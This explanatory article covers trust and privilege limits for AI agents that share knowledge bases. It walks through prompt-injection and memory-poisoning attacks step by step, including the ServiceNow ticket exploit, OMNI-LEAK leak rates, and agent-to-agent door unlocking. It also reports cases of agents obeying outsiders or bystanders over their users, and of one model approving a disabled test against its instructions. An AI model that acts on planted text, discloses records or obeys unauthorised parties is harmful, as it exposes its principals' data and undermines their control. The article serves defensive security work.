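# How to bound trust and privileges between AI agents that share knowledge bases

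## What does it mean for AI agents to share a knowledge base?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to act on their own, such as by searching a company's files, updating a database or sending a message. Organisations increasingly connect several agents to the same store of information, and those agents often work for different owners and hold different rights. One agent might be allowed to read and change everything in the store, while another, run by a business partner, can only add a line to it. This creates an old security problem, in which a party with few rights tries to get a program with many rights to act for it. Language models make the problem harder because they receive both instructions and information as text.

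### Agents, tool calls and retrieval

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside a software loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A chatbot that only answers questions has no such loop, so it does not count as an agent.

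Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a scheme in which the developer lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take. The model then outputs a structured request, such as the name of a database query with its arguments. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the query and puts the result into the conversation. This round trip is a tool call. Between the request and its execution, other software, called an enforcement point, can allow or block the operation. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count reading as a tool call, along with writing and sending, and rightly, since outsiders often have no right to read the data.

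Most agents use a knowledge base through retrieval. A model can draw only on what it learned in training and the text in its input. When a task requires other information, such as the tolerance of a particular bracket, software searches the knowledge base and adds the passages that seem to match to the model's input. The person who set the task usually doesn't choose those passages and may never see them.

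A knowledge base is any store that agents read from or write to, such as a folder of documents, a set of database tables, or a queue of help-desk tickets. Reid and colleagues mention agents that sort incoming IT tickets and resolve routine ones by themselves, including requests for access. Such an agent can grant access rights, and it reads text written by anyone who can submit a ticket.

Shared memory is a newer way for agents to share a knowledge base. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* defines a memory store as a collection of text documents that an agent sees as a directory of files and keeps from one session to the next. Anthropic syncs each session's changes across all sessions that share the store. The developer can make a store read-only, so that the file system rejects writes, but the default is read-write. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a more careful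 split, with a read-only store for the whole organisation and writable stores for individual users. Unless someone sets up that split, an agent that only needs to look things up can also change them.

Reid and colleagues consulted firms in insurance, finance and online retail, and found that companies rarely connected their agents deliberately as of mid-2026. They also found that agents working for different people may interact through shared documents, calendars and code. An agent can affect another without exchanging messages with it, by writing something the other reads, so a shared store works as a communication channel even when nobody set it up as one.

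### Principals, privileges and least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the word "principal" for whoever holds rights on a computer shared by many people. The system grants authorisations to a principal and therefore holds it accountable. Today a principal may be a person, an organisation, an agent or a service. One person can also be several principals. For example, a user who looks after valuable records might log in under a different identity for unrelated work, so that a mistake in that work can't damage the records.

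A privilege is a right to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as reading the price table. Authority is everything a principal is entitled to do or cause at a given moment. Zhou and Zhang (2026) also distinguish authority from a single permission in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. They warn that the tools available to an agent show only what it can attempt, which may be more than anyone authorised. They also warn that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read a document is not necessarily authorised to send it to someone else.

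Saltzer and Schroeder's best-known contribution is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage a program can do. They also pointed out that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine if few programs hold it. A less famous principle from the same paper, which fits shared knowledge bases even better, is that designers should minimise the mechanisms that several users share, because anything shared is a potential path for information between them.

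Suppose a manufacturer owns a store that it shares with one of its suppliers. The store holds four classes of record: part specifications, delivery notes, contract prices for all of the manufacturer's suppliers (including this one's competitors), and the list of approved suppliers. The supplier's agent may read specifications and add delivery notes. The manufacturer's agent may read and write everything, but its only task is to reconcile deliveries, which means checking each delivery note against the specification and recording on the note whether the two match. Bold type marks the rights the manufacturer's agent has but doesn't need.

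| Class of record | Supplier's agent may | Manufacturer's agent may | Reconciling deliveries requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part specifications | read | read, **write** | read |
| Delivery notes | add | read, write | read, write |
| Contract prices | nothing | **read, write** | nothing |
| Approved-supplier list | nothing | **read, write** | nothing |

Five of the manufacturer's agent's eight rights are excess. A developer can produce exactly this table just by accepting a read-write default for the whole store. From here on, "internal agent" means the manufacturer's agent, because the owner of the knowledge base runs it, and "external agent" means the supplier's agent.

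The supplier is a legitimate user of the store, with a contract and an account. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in protecting a general-purpose system was that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. They distinguished unauthorized release of information from unauthorized modification. In the example, release would mean the supplier learning what its competitors charge, and modification might mean the supplier changing the approved-supplier list.

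### The confused deputy

The excess rights matter more because others besides the manufacturer may be able to use them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how this can happen with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its billing records in a directory called SYSX, along with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler logged statistics about its own use to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files anywhere in that directory. Customers who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there and, because it did, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

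The customer had no right to change that file and never touched it directly. Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler either. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who had started it, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. A program is a confused deputy when a party that lacks its rights gets it to use them on that party's behalf.

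Least privilege would have saved the billing records if the compiler's licence had covered only the statistics file. But a customer could then have named the statistics file as the destination, and the compiler would have overwritten it, as Hardy notes. Limiting a deputy's rights to what its job needs reduces what others can do through it, but others can still misuse the rights that remain. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of typing a name, and a customer with no token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

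In the invented example the internal agent stands where the compiler stood. The supplier's delivery note does the work of the file name.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Hardy's customer needed a field that accepted a file name, but an attacker might be able to use almost any text that a language model reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that place instructions in content a system is likely to retrieve while it works for someone else. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system. The paper compares letting a model process untrusted retrieved text to letting a computer run arbitrary code.

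*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (December 2025), describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. Language models offer no such separation. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved documents into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which the model predicts the next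 token. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that the same layers of the model process the whole sequence.

Developers tag text in the sequence to mark whether it came from the user or a tool, and train models to give the tags different weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally distinguish text by these tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning. The reasoning registered as reasoning at an average of 85% with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as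 user text.

So the tag made almost no difference, and the model identified the text mostly by its style. The gardening test used one open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others, where text that sounded like a user's request registered as one even under a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least of this confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

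Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture so that, from the first layer onward, the model explicitly represents which tokens are executable and which are data. Models with this change separated the two better, even without dedicated safety training, but the improvement falls short of the guarantee a database gives. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers should then assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the agent has.

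Models ignore many planted instructions, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success. But nobody can predict which instructions a model will ignore.

David C describes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the example, an internal agent that opens a delivery note from the supplier would lose its access to prices and to the approved-supplier list, which is what the manufacturer should want. But it would also lose the right to mark the note as reconciled, because the supplier's agent may only add notes. Someone still has to decide which rights the agent needs to keep for its task.

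### What "trusting another agent" can mean

Trusting another agent involves at least three separate decisions, which carry very different risks.

One question is whether the internal agent should believe what the other agent reports. Suppose a delivery note records that 400 brackets arrived on Tuesday. The internal agent can accept the figure or check it against the warehouse count.

A separate question is whether to do what the other agent asks. If the same note also asks for the current contract prices, a reliable bracket count is no reason to send them. Zhou and Zhang describe this distinction in terms of authority, saying that a retrieved document may supply facts for a decision without gaining any power to approve a disclosure. Agents don't observe this distinction by default. Reid and colleagues list as one risk factor that an agent tends to treat another agent's request as sanctioned.

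The manufacturer's agent might also pass on rights by giving the supplier's agent standing permission to read contract prices, if its own rights allowed this. Saltzer and Schroeder called this propagation, meaning that a principal with access to something authorises another principal to access it. It is usually the most serious of these decisions, because the supplier's agent could then read prices at any time without involving the manufacturer's agent, until someone revoked the permission. It also raises the question of how an agent can prove on whose behalf it acts.

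The two decisions can have different outcomes. A supplier's agent may count brackets perfectly and still pass along a malicious request that someone planted in its input. A false belief can also do harm if the agent that holds it has more rights than it needs. For example, a delivery note might falsely state that the two companies agreed on a new bracket price last week. An internal agent that believes the note and has write access to the price table may change the correct price to the false one. A filter that looks for hidden commands would find nothing, because the note contains no request. An internal agent with only the three rights that reconciliation requires could not change the price even if it believed the note.

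## How can an outsider get an internal agent to disclose records?

Suppose the supplier wants to know what its competitors charge. Its own agent can't read the contract prices, but the manufacturer's internal agent can. The supplier's agent could ask the internal agent for them. Or the supplier could put instructions in a delivery note and wait for the manufacturer's staff to ask the internal agent to read it. Either way the internal agent becomes a confused deputy, but the defence that stops a direct request doesn't stop the instructions in the note.

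### Asking the agent directly

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give an exact condition for the direct request. They write R for the set of permissions, so that a pair (a, b) belongs to R when a may access b. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

- (user, resource) is not in R, but
- (agent, resource) is in R.

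Their example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The system knows who the employee is, and the employee has no right to read the HR database. The agent has that right because it does administrative work there, and it answers using its own rights when it should use the employee's. The supplier's request meets the same condition, since R contains the pair (internal agent, contract prices) but not (supplier's agent, contract prices).

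An outsider can get an agent to disclose records by asking for them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers sent agents requests from people who did not own them, including strangers whom the owner had never mentioned. The agents complied with most of these requests and disclosed 124 email records, among other things. They refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious, such as those for their own configuration files. One tester told an agent that time was running out and also asked for the emails of unrelated people.

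*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested disclosure with agents on both sides. One agent held confidential information, and another asked for help with a task that needed only a little of it. For example, a project manager's agent needed the total payroll for a budget but no individual salaries. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the other to low, medium or high, and counted how often it revealed more than the task required over 1,488 exchanges. With a GPT model, the rate rose from 5% at low trust to 41% at high trust. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, it rose from 5% to 71%.

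Part of that rise comes from the design, because the trust setting also controlled how strictly the agent refused and how much detail it gave. Comparing scenarios is more informative. The agents disclosed too much in 41% of exchanges when the request was urgent or unusual, but in only 20% when the other agent was impersonating someone, where the hostility was more open and easier to spot.

Ordinary software can block direct requests without relying on the model to detect them. Before each operation, an enforcement point checks the caller's rights and blocks anything the caller couldn't do alone. Running the agent with the caller's rights instead of its own has the same effect. Either way, the permissions must be fine-grained enough. If a project manager may see the payroll total but not the salaries, a system that grants access only by whole tables can't grant access to the total alone.

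### Leaving text for someone else's agent

Suppose a purchasing manager at the manufacturer asks the internal agent to process delivery notes, and the supplier has written a request for its competitors' prices into one of them. The manager is allowed to read every record in the store. When the internal agent tries to fetch the prices, the enforcement point looks up the manager's rights and correctly finds that the manager is entitled to see the prices. The supplier isn't entitled to see them, but the enforcement point checks only the rights of the caller, which here is the manager.

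An outsider can use indirect prompt injection. Siu and colleagues define it separately from the confused deputy, although in both cases the agent uses its rights for a party that lacks them. Under their definition, at least one input that the agent followed as instructions came from a source the system has not authenticated, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second condition excludes cases such as a cooking agent that follows a recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F. The website is unauthenticated, but following it is what the user wanted. A rule against all outside instructions would prevent the agent from doing such tasks.

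The word "unauthenticated" is a poor fit for a shared knowledge base. The supplier has an account, so the store may record who wrote the note, but that doesn't show whether the supplier is allowed to direct the agent to read prices.

The formula that Siu and colleagues use to sum up their conditions also has a gap, because it accepts any outside instruction that serves the task. They count it as a violation when a recipe page tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use, since only the user may choose the card. But the formula would allow this instruction, because buying the ingredients serves the task. It would also allow a delivery note that told the internal agent to check the parts against an outdated specification.

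The larger difficulty is that software can't reliably compute either part of the condition. One part requires inferring from the workings of a neural network which of the model's inputs caused an action, and the other requires judging whether the action serves the task. Siu and colleagues treat both as ideal functions that real defences can only approximate. By contrast, looking up whether a caller may read a table gives an exact answer every time, so a company can close off direct requests completely and still have no comparable fix for planted text.

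### The ServiceNow case

A test on a commercial product shows planted text at work from start to finish. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and similar services, and its Now Assist platform adds AI agents. Aaron Costello, who led security research at the software-security company AppOmni, found that one user's ticket could make an administrator's agents copy out a ticket that the user had no right to read. The Hacker News covered the finding in November 2025. The test went as follows:

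1. Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's.
2. As this user, he opened a ticket and wrote instructions in its description for any agent that might read it. They directed the agent to another, protected ticket.
3. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. This agent's job was to read tickets and summarise them.
4. The instructions called for more than that, so the platform looked for another agent that could help. It found a record-management agent, which could read, create and update records across many tables.
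5. The second agent read the protected ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket. The attacker owned that ticket and could open it normally.

No permission check failed. Now Assist agents run with the rights of the user who started the interaction, unless someone configures them otherwise. This is the standard protection against direct requests, and it would have blocked the attacker from simply asking an agent for the protected ticket. But here an administrator had started the interaction, so the agents had an administrator's rights. The damage that planted text can do therefore depends on the rights of the user whose agent reads it.

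The attacker also needed no way to send data out of the company, because he could read it in a ticket that both sides could open. In other tests, Costello got agents to change the system itself by giving a malicious user the administrator role. Where the platform could send email, he got them to send records outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

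Three default settings let the first agent recruit the second. The language models that customers could choose, including the default, supported "agent discovery", which lets one agent find others. The platform put agents deployed to the same channel on the same team, often without the customer realising. It also marked each agent as discoverable when someone published it.

ServiceNow told Costello that all this was intended behaviour, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Each component did work as designed, but the default settings connected an agent that reads text from anyone to an agent that can edit records. AppOmni reports that most users and even administrators don't know that the components behind this exist.

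AppOmni advises customers to:

- require a person's approval before an agent uses a tool that changes records or sends email
- leave off a system setting that would override this approval (it is off by default)
- split agents into teams that each hold only what one task needs
- monitor what the agents do.

AppOmni sells a monitoring product, AgentGuard, and its account of the attack also advertises it. That is a reason to discount AppOmni's enthusiasm for monitoring, but not the finding itself, which ServiceNow confirmed.

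Splitting the teams looks like the best of the four. It would have stopped this attack, because the agent that read the ticket could not have reached the one that edited records. It applies least privilege to which agents may call which. It would not help if a single agent could both read outsiders' text and edit protected records, and AppOmni acknowledges that some risk remains. Approval depends on people noticing a bad request among many good ones.

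### How often planted text succeeds

Costello's test shows that the attack can work, but not how often. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a common arrangement in which an orchestrator agent splits up the user's request and passes the parts to specialised agents. In its set-up, one of these agents queried an employee database and another sent emails.

The database had a public table and a private one, which held the employees' social security numbers. Naik and colleagues set up access control so that if the user lacked permission to access the private table, the database agent could not read it or even learn that it existed. An attacker who asked for the numbers directly would get nothing, however persuasive the request.

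But the attacker could write to one field of the public table, the department name. The attack began when an employee with access to the private table asked a harmless question about departments. While looking for the answer, the database agent read the planted text, fetched the social security numbers and passed them to the orchestrator with a demand to send them on. The orchestrator then told the email agent to send them to the attacker. The planted text had to work on all three agents in turn, although only the database agent read the database.

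Naik and colleagues wrote ten attack texts, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knew the layout of the private table and one for an attacker who had to leave the agent to find the data. They combined these 20 texts with five harmless questions and three sizes of database, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They counted a leak only if the correct numbers reached the correct address.

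In a variant without the email agent, the planted text contained instructions for the database agent to copy the private data into the public table, where the attacker could read it. The table below gives the average number of questions per leak, so a lower number means a more vulnerable model. Where the table gives a range, it covers the three database sizes.

| Model | Email, layout known | Email, layout unknown | Copy to public table, layout known | Copy to public table, layout unknown |
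|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 | 4 | 8–13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 | 3–4 | 24–62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 | 8–10 | 42–63 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, otherwise no leak | no leak | 16–100 | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leak | no leak | 9–12 | 78–500 |

Hiding the database's layout made the attacks less frequent but did not stop them on the three weakest models. The database's size did not consistently change the number of questions, but larger databases lost more data because a successful attack took the whole column of 5, 20 or 100 numbers at once.

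Claude Sonnet 4 looks safe in the email columns but clearly isn't in the others. With the layout known, it copied private data into the public table about once in every ten questions. The planted text was almost identical in both set-ups. The model often flagged it as malicious in the email version, but in one logged run of the copying version it treated the text as a technical obstacle to work around. Naik and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that safety training had taught the model to recognise phishing, so an unfamiliar email address revealed the attack. Whatever the cause, the email results were a badly misleading guide to the risk of copying. An agent that only answers questions has no need to write to the public table, and the copying attack would have failed without that right.

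A strong orchestrator did not make up for weak agents below it. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, data leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted text before passing it up, which hid the text's purpose and removed wording that the orchestrator might have treated as suspicious. With the models swapped, data leaked in only two of the six conditions, at a rate of at most one in 84 questions. If a company can afford a robust model for only some of its agents, these results suggest using it for the ones that read outsiders' text.

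Planting an attack text in the database lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the harmless questions from 92–100% to 62–78%. A company that noticed its agent getting simple questions wrong would have a reason to look at the data.

### What a low rate means in practice

A leak once in 500 questions may sound tolerable. Naik and colleagues point out that at this rate a company of 100 people could lose data within five days. The sum is easy to work through. If each person asks one question a day, the company asks n = 100 × d questions in d days. With a probability p of a leak at each question, the expected number of leaks is n × p, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/500:

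| Time | Questions | Expected leaks | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5 days | 500 | 1 | 63% |
| 20 days | 2,000 | 4 | 98% |

The probability of at least one leak is more useful here than the expected count, because the first leak exposes the entire column and a second adds little. An expected count of one after five days does not make a leak certain by then, since some companies would have two or three in that time and others none.

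This calculation assumes that every question leads the agent to the planted text and that everyone who asks has access to the private table. Both were true in the experiment, where all five questions concerned departments. In a real company, most questions would be about something else. If one in 20 led the agent to the planted text, the expected wait for a leak would be 100 days instead of five, and the probability of a leak in the first five days would fall to about 5%. The attacker can wait, though, because the text stays in the database until someone removes it.

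The figure of 500 is also uncertain, because it rests on a single success in 500 runs with o4-mini on the smallest database. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Similarly, "no leak" means only that none of these ten texts succeeded in a few hundred attempts.

### Do newer models resist?

The models in that experiment all date from 2025, and some newer ones do far better on similar tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing prompt-injection benchmark so that an orchestrator divides each task among specialised agents. Without any added defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5% against Claude Fable 5. None of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5.

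Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking that zero as evidence of general robustness, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might still work. Claude Fable 5 also refused many of the benchmark's harmless tasks, so some of its resistance may be caution about the whole setting. Zero in 949 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, twice the rate in the calculation above.

Other tests from 2026 gave much worse results. In one set of tasks from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which includes work on legal filings, attacks through planted content succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 56% against Gemini 3 Pro, but only 10% to 13% against Claude Opus 4.6. One of the most effective attacks, which redirected confidential emails to the wrong recipient, worked on GPT-5.2 in up to 88% of attempts. Differences in the attacks and tasks probably account for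 much of the gap between the tests, since the model that failed more than half the time and the one that never failed are only a single version number apart. A company therefore can't assume that a rate from one benchmark will hold for its own agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also reran the OMNI-LEAK arrangement with GPT-5.2, with each agent using CaMeL, a defence that fixes an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data. No attack succeeded in five runs, but this is weak evidence that the defence works, because an undefended model that leaked once in 17 questions would get through five questions without a leak about three times in four. CaMeL's design is a better reason to expect it to work here, since planted text cannot add a query of the private table to a plan the agent has already made.

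The most worrying result for recent models concerns text that doesn't look like an attack. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models everyday tasks, such as changing a password, in simulated apps. In some versions, a record contained an injected instruction to do something unrelated. In others, a person involved in the task sent a message asking for a change that only the user had the right to make, such as a friend proposing a different password.

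In runs with several hazards at once, agents that had read the injected text followed it 19.5% of the time. Agents that had read the message from a person without authority followed it 46.2% of the time. The strongest models showed the biggest contrast when each hazard appeared alone:

| Model | Tasks completed, no hazard | With injected text | With a request from someone without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
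| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 93.7% | 45.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 90.7% | 66.7% |

These models now almost never follow crude injections, but they often follow a bystander's instructions over the user's. They did so at similar rates whoever sent the message, and about as often when it concerned money or passwords as when it concerned something reversible. The experiment may overstate the problem a little, because in most scenarios the user told the agent to read the user's texts or emails, which gives the agent some reason to treat those messages as important. It also tested changes to a task rather than the disclosure of information. Still, a supplier that wanted prices might do better with a polite, plausible question in a delivery note than with anything that resembles an attack.

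### When one agent asks another

In the ServiceNow and OMNI-LEAK cases, the outsider only had to write text, and the internal agents then recruited each other. An outsider with its own agent inside the system can skip that step. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulated home. The user installs a third-party web-search application that comes with a search agent, whose built-in instructions the user can't see. The home already has an agent that controls the door locks, and the search agent has no access to the tool that unlocks the door.

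Whenever the user searches for something, the search agent asks the lock agent to open the front door, and it does. The researchers built this on a framework in which every agent receives every message, so the search agent didn't need to know which agent to ask. The same attack worked on two other systems, including one where agents message each other individually. It also worked with an honest search agent when the researchers planted the request in web content it retrieved. These are proofs of concept, with no reported success rates.

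Checking the caller's permissions could stop this attack, but only if the system treats the search agent as the caller. The search agent isn't allowed to unlock the door, so the system would refuse the request in either version. But the search agent is working for the homeowner, who is allowed to unlock the door, so a system that checked only the homeowner's permissions would open it. A multi-agent system therefore needs to identify both the agent making the request and the person it works for, and check that both are allowed to do what the request involves.

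Without such a check, the outcome depends on how readily the lock agent's model obeys other agents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malicious software on a test machine when given the same command in three ways. Seventeen ran it at least once when it came in the user's prompt, 15 when it came in a retrieved document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on, including the three that had resisted the document.

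The researchers' conclusion that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy rests on weaker evidence than "100%" suggests. They called a model vulnerable if it ran the command once in up to 18 attempts, so the figures show that each model can fail but not how often. Three models account for the difference between the results for documents and agents. The researchers had also set up the receiving agent solely to carry out the other agent's instructions, with only a minimal reminder about security. Many real systems may have the same design, so the result is relevant, but it doesn't show that models trust agents more than they trust people. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31% success rate for attacks carried in messages between agents, which is high enough to matter but well below 100%.

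Sometimes the receiving agent can't tell that anything is wrong. In another test, Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked an orchestrator to send a coworker a summary of the applicants. The orchestrator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to a messaging agent, which sent the summary to the coworker and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. All three agents ran GPT-5.2 with the CaMeL defence, which stops retrieved text from changing an agent's plan. But the messaging agent received the text from the orchestrator rather than retrieving it, and it treated the orchestrator's messages as its user's instructions.

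Newer models do resist a teammate that openly pushes them to do something unsafe. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models passed at least 93% of the tests of resisting such pressure and reporting misconduct, while open-weight models resisted the pressure in 75% of tests. Models mostly failed when they judged that breaking a rule would do no harm. In one coding task, a teammate switched off a faulty test that was blocking correct code and asked only for approval. Claude Opus approved the change three times, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. It refused every time when switching off a check could have hurt someone, such as a person with a sesame allergy. A request for a competitor's bracket price is more like the faulty test than the allergy check, because it doesn't look dangerous to a model that doesn't know who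 will read the answer.

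## What happens when an agent writes false or hostile entries?

The supplier's agent has permission to add delivery notes, so it can add a false one without breaking any access rule. The manufacturer's agents may then act on the note and write further records that rely on it. Researchers use "poisoning" to mean putting false or hostile entries into a store that agents read.

### Why a stored entry can do more harm than a message

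*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of its input.

Sharing the store makes this worse because the entry also reaches agents that never dealt with its author. Agents also summarise what they read. A stock report drawn from fifty delivery notes may not mention the supplier, so an agent that would have doubted the supplier's note has no obvious reason to doubt the report.

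If an agent starts every task afresh, its developer can argue that it is safe as long as the current input is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that this argument fails once stored records can shape, or even authorise, the agent's next actions.

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, defines poisoning for n agents that share a store K. Agent i answers a query q with a decision function dᵢ(q, Retrieve(K, q)), which depends on the query and on whatever the search returns. The attacker inserts an entry k\* = (e\*, c\*). Here c\* is the harmful content, and e\* is its embedding, a list of numbers that the search software uses to match entries to queries. The attack works if, for some target query q\*:

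- Retrieve(K ∪ {k\*}, q\*) contains k\*, and
- this corrupts the output of dᵢ.

The agents share the store and the search and differ only in their decision functions. One well-placed entry therefore reaches every agent that asks q\* and is allowed to read it, so a single write gives the attacker up to n chances to succeed.

Ge also warns of a feedback loop, in which an affected agent keeps writing poisoned entries as it works and other agents retrieve them. If each poisoned entry leads to r new ones on average, and r is below 1, the loop dies out after about 1/(1 − r) entries in total, which is two for r = 0.5 and ten for r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, nothing in the loop itself limits the damage. Ge's experiments are about filtering tool calls, so they don't measure r.

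### Why filters miss false facts

A poisoned entry doesn't need to contain an instruction. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four ways in which outside text gets into an agent's memory:

- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- The agent has standing orders to save anything relevant, and judges that the text qualifies.
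- The software condenses a long session to save space, and the text survives in the summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker suggested.

One test entry was an explicit instruction to the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. Another was a sentence in a network document claiming that staff routinely re-enter their credentials at a certain web address. Unlike the first, this entry contains no command to the agent, and it looks like the rest of the document.

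Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection filters on both types of entry. The best one, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the entries with telltale patterns such as commands, but only 42.5% of those without them. PIGuard caught 52% and 18%, respectively. Retraining PIGuard on poisoned-memory examples raised its detection rate to 47% for entries without telltale patterns, but lowered it to 48% for entries with them.

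More training may help a little, but the text of an entry often doesn't contain the information a filter needs to detect that it's false. For example, if an entry records that 400 brackets arrived, someone has to count the brackets to verify it.

### What the experiments measured

Early attacks required a fairly powerful attacker. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted a few examples of past tasks with harmful solutions in the stores of three agents, which handled driving, question answering and health records. They also computed a trigger, a short phrase that, when included in a user's request, makes the search return the planted examples. They looked for wording that moved the embeddings of requests containing the trigger close together and far from those of ordinary requests.

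With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, requests containing the trigger retrieved the planted examples 82% of the time and produced the harmful result 63% of the time. Performance on other requests fell by less than 1%.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls this kind of attack impractical because the attacker needs direct access to the store or the agent. That objection is weaker for a shared knowledge base, where the supplier has write access by contract. The supplier's bigger obstacle would be getting the manufacturer's staff to type the trigger.

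Dash and colleagues dropped both requirements. Their attacker could only place text where the agent would read it during an ordinary task. The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, and checked first whether the planted text got into memory and then whether it changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. In the table, "worked" means both happened, and its rate is the product of the two rates they report.

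| Type of entry | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: worked | HERMES: stored | HERMES: worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives a routine reply | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| Claim repeated until it survives condensing | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| False fact | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
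| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 36% |

Both programs used the same language model, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. This made a fiftyfold difference for false facts, more than any of the filters achieved.

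Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems by placing a single poisoned tool result in the first session of each run and following it through the 2 to 34 ordinary tasks that came after. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, with attack texts that another model had improved by trial and error. The last column counts only later tasks in which the agent retrieved poison. It gives the share in which the agent retrieved a newer copy, meaning an entry written or rewritten after the first session.

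| Memory system | Stored | Followed at once | Followed in at least one later task | Retrievals with a newer copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 19% | 71% | 63% |
| Memora | 99% | 25% | 67% | 52% |
| Letta | 96% | 26% | 51% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 10% | 40% | 46% |
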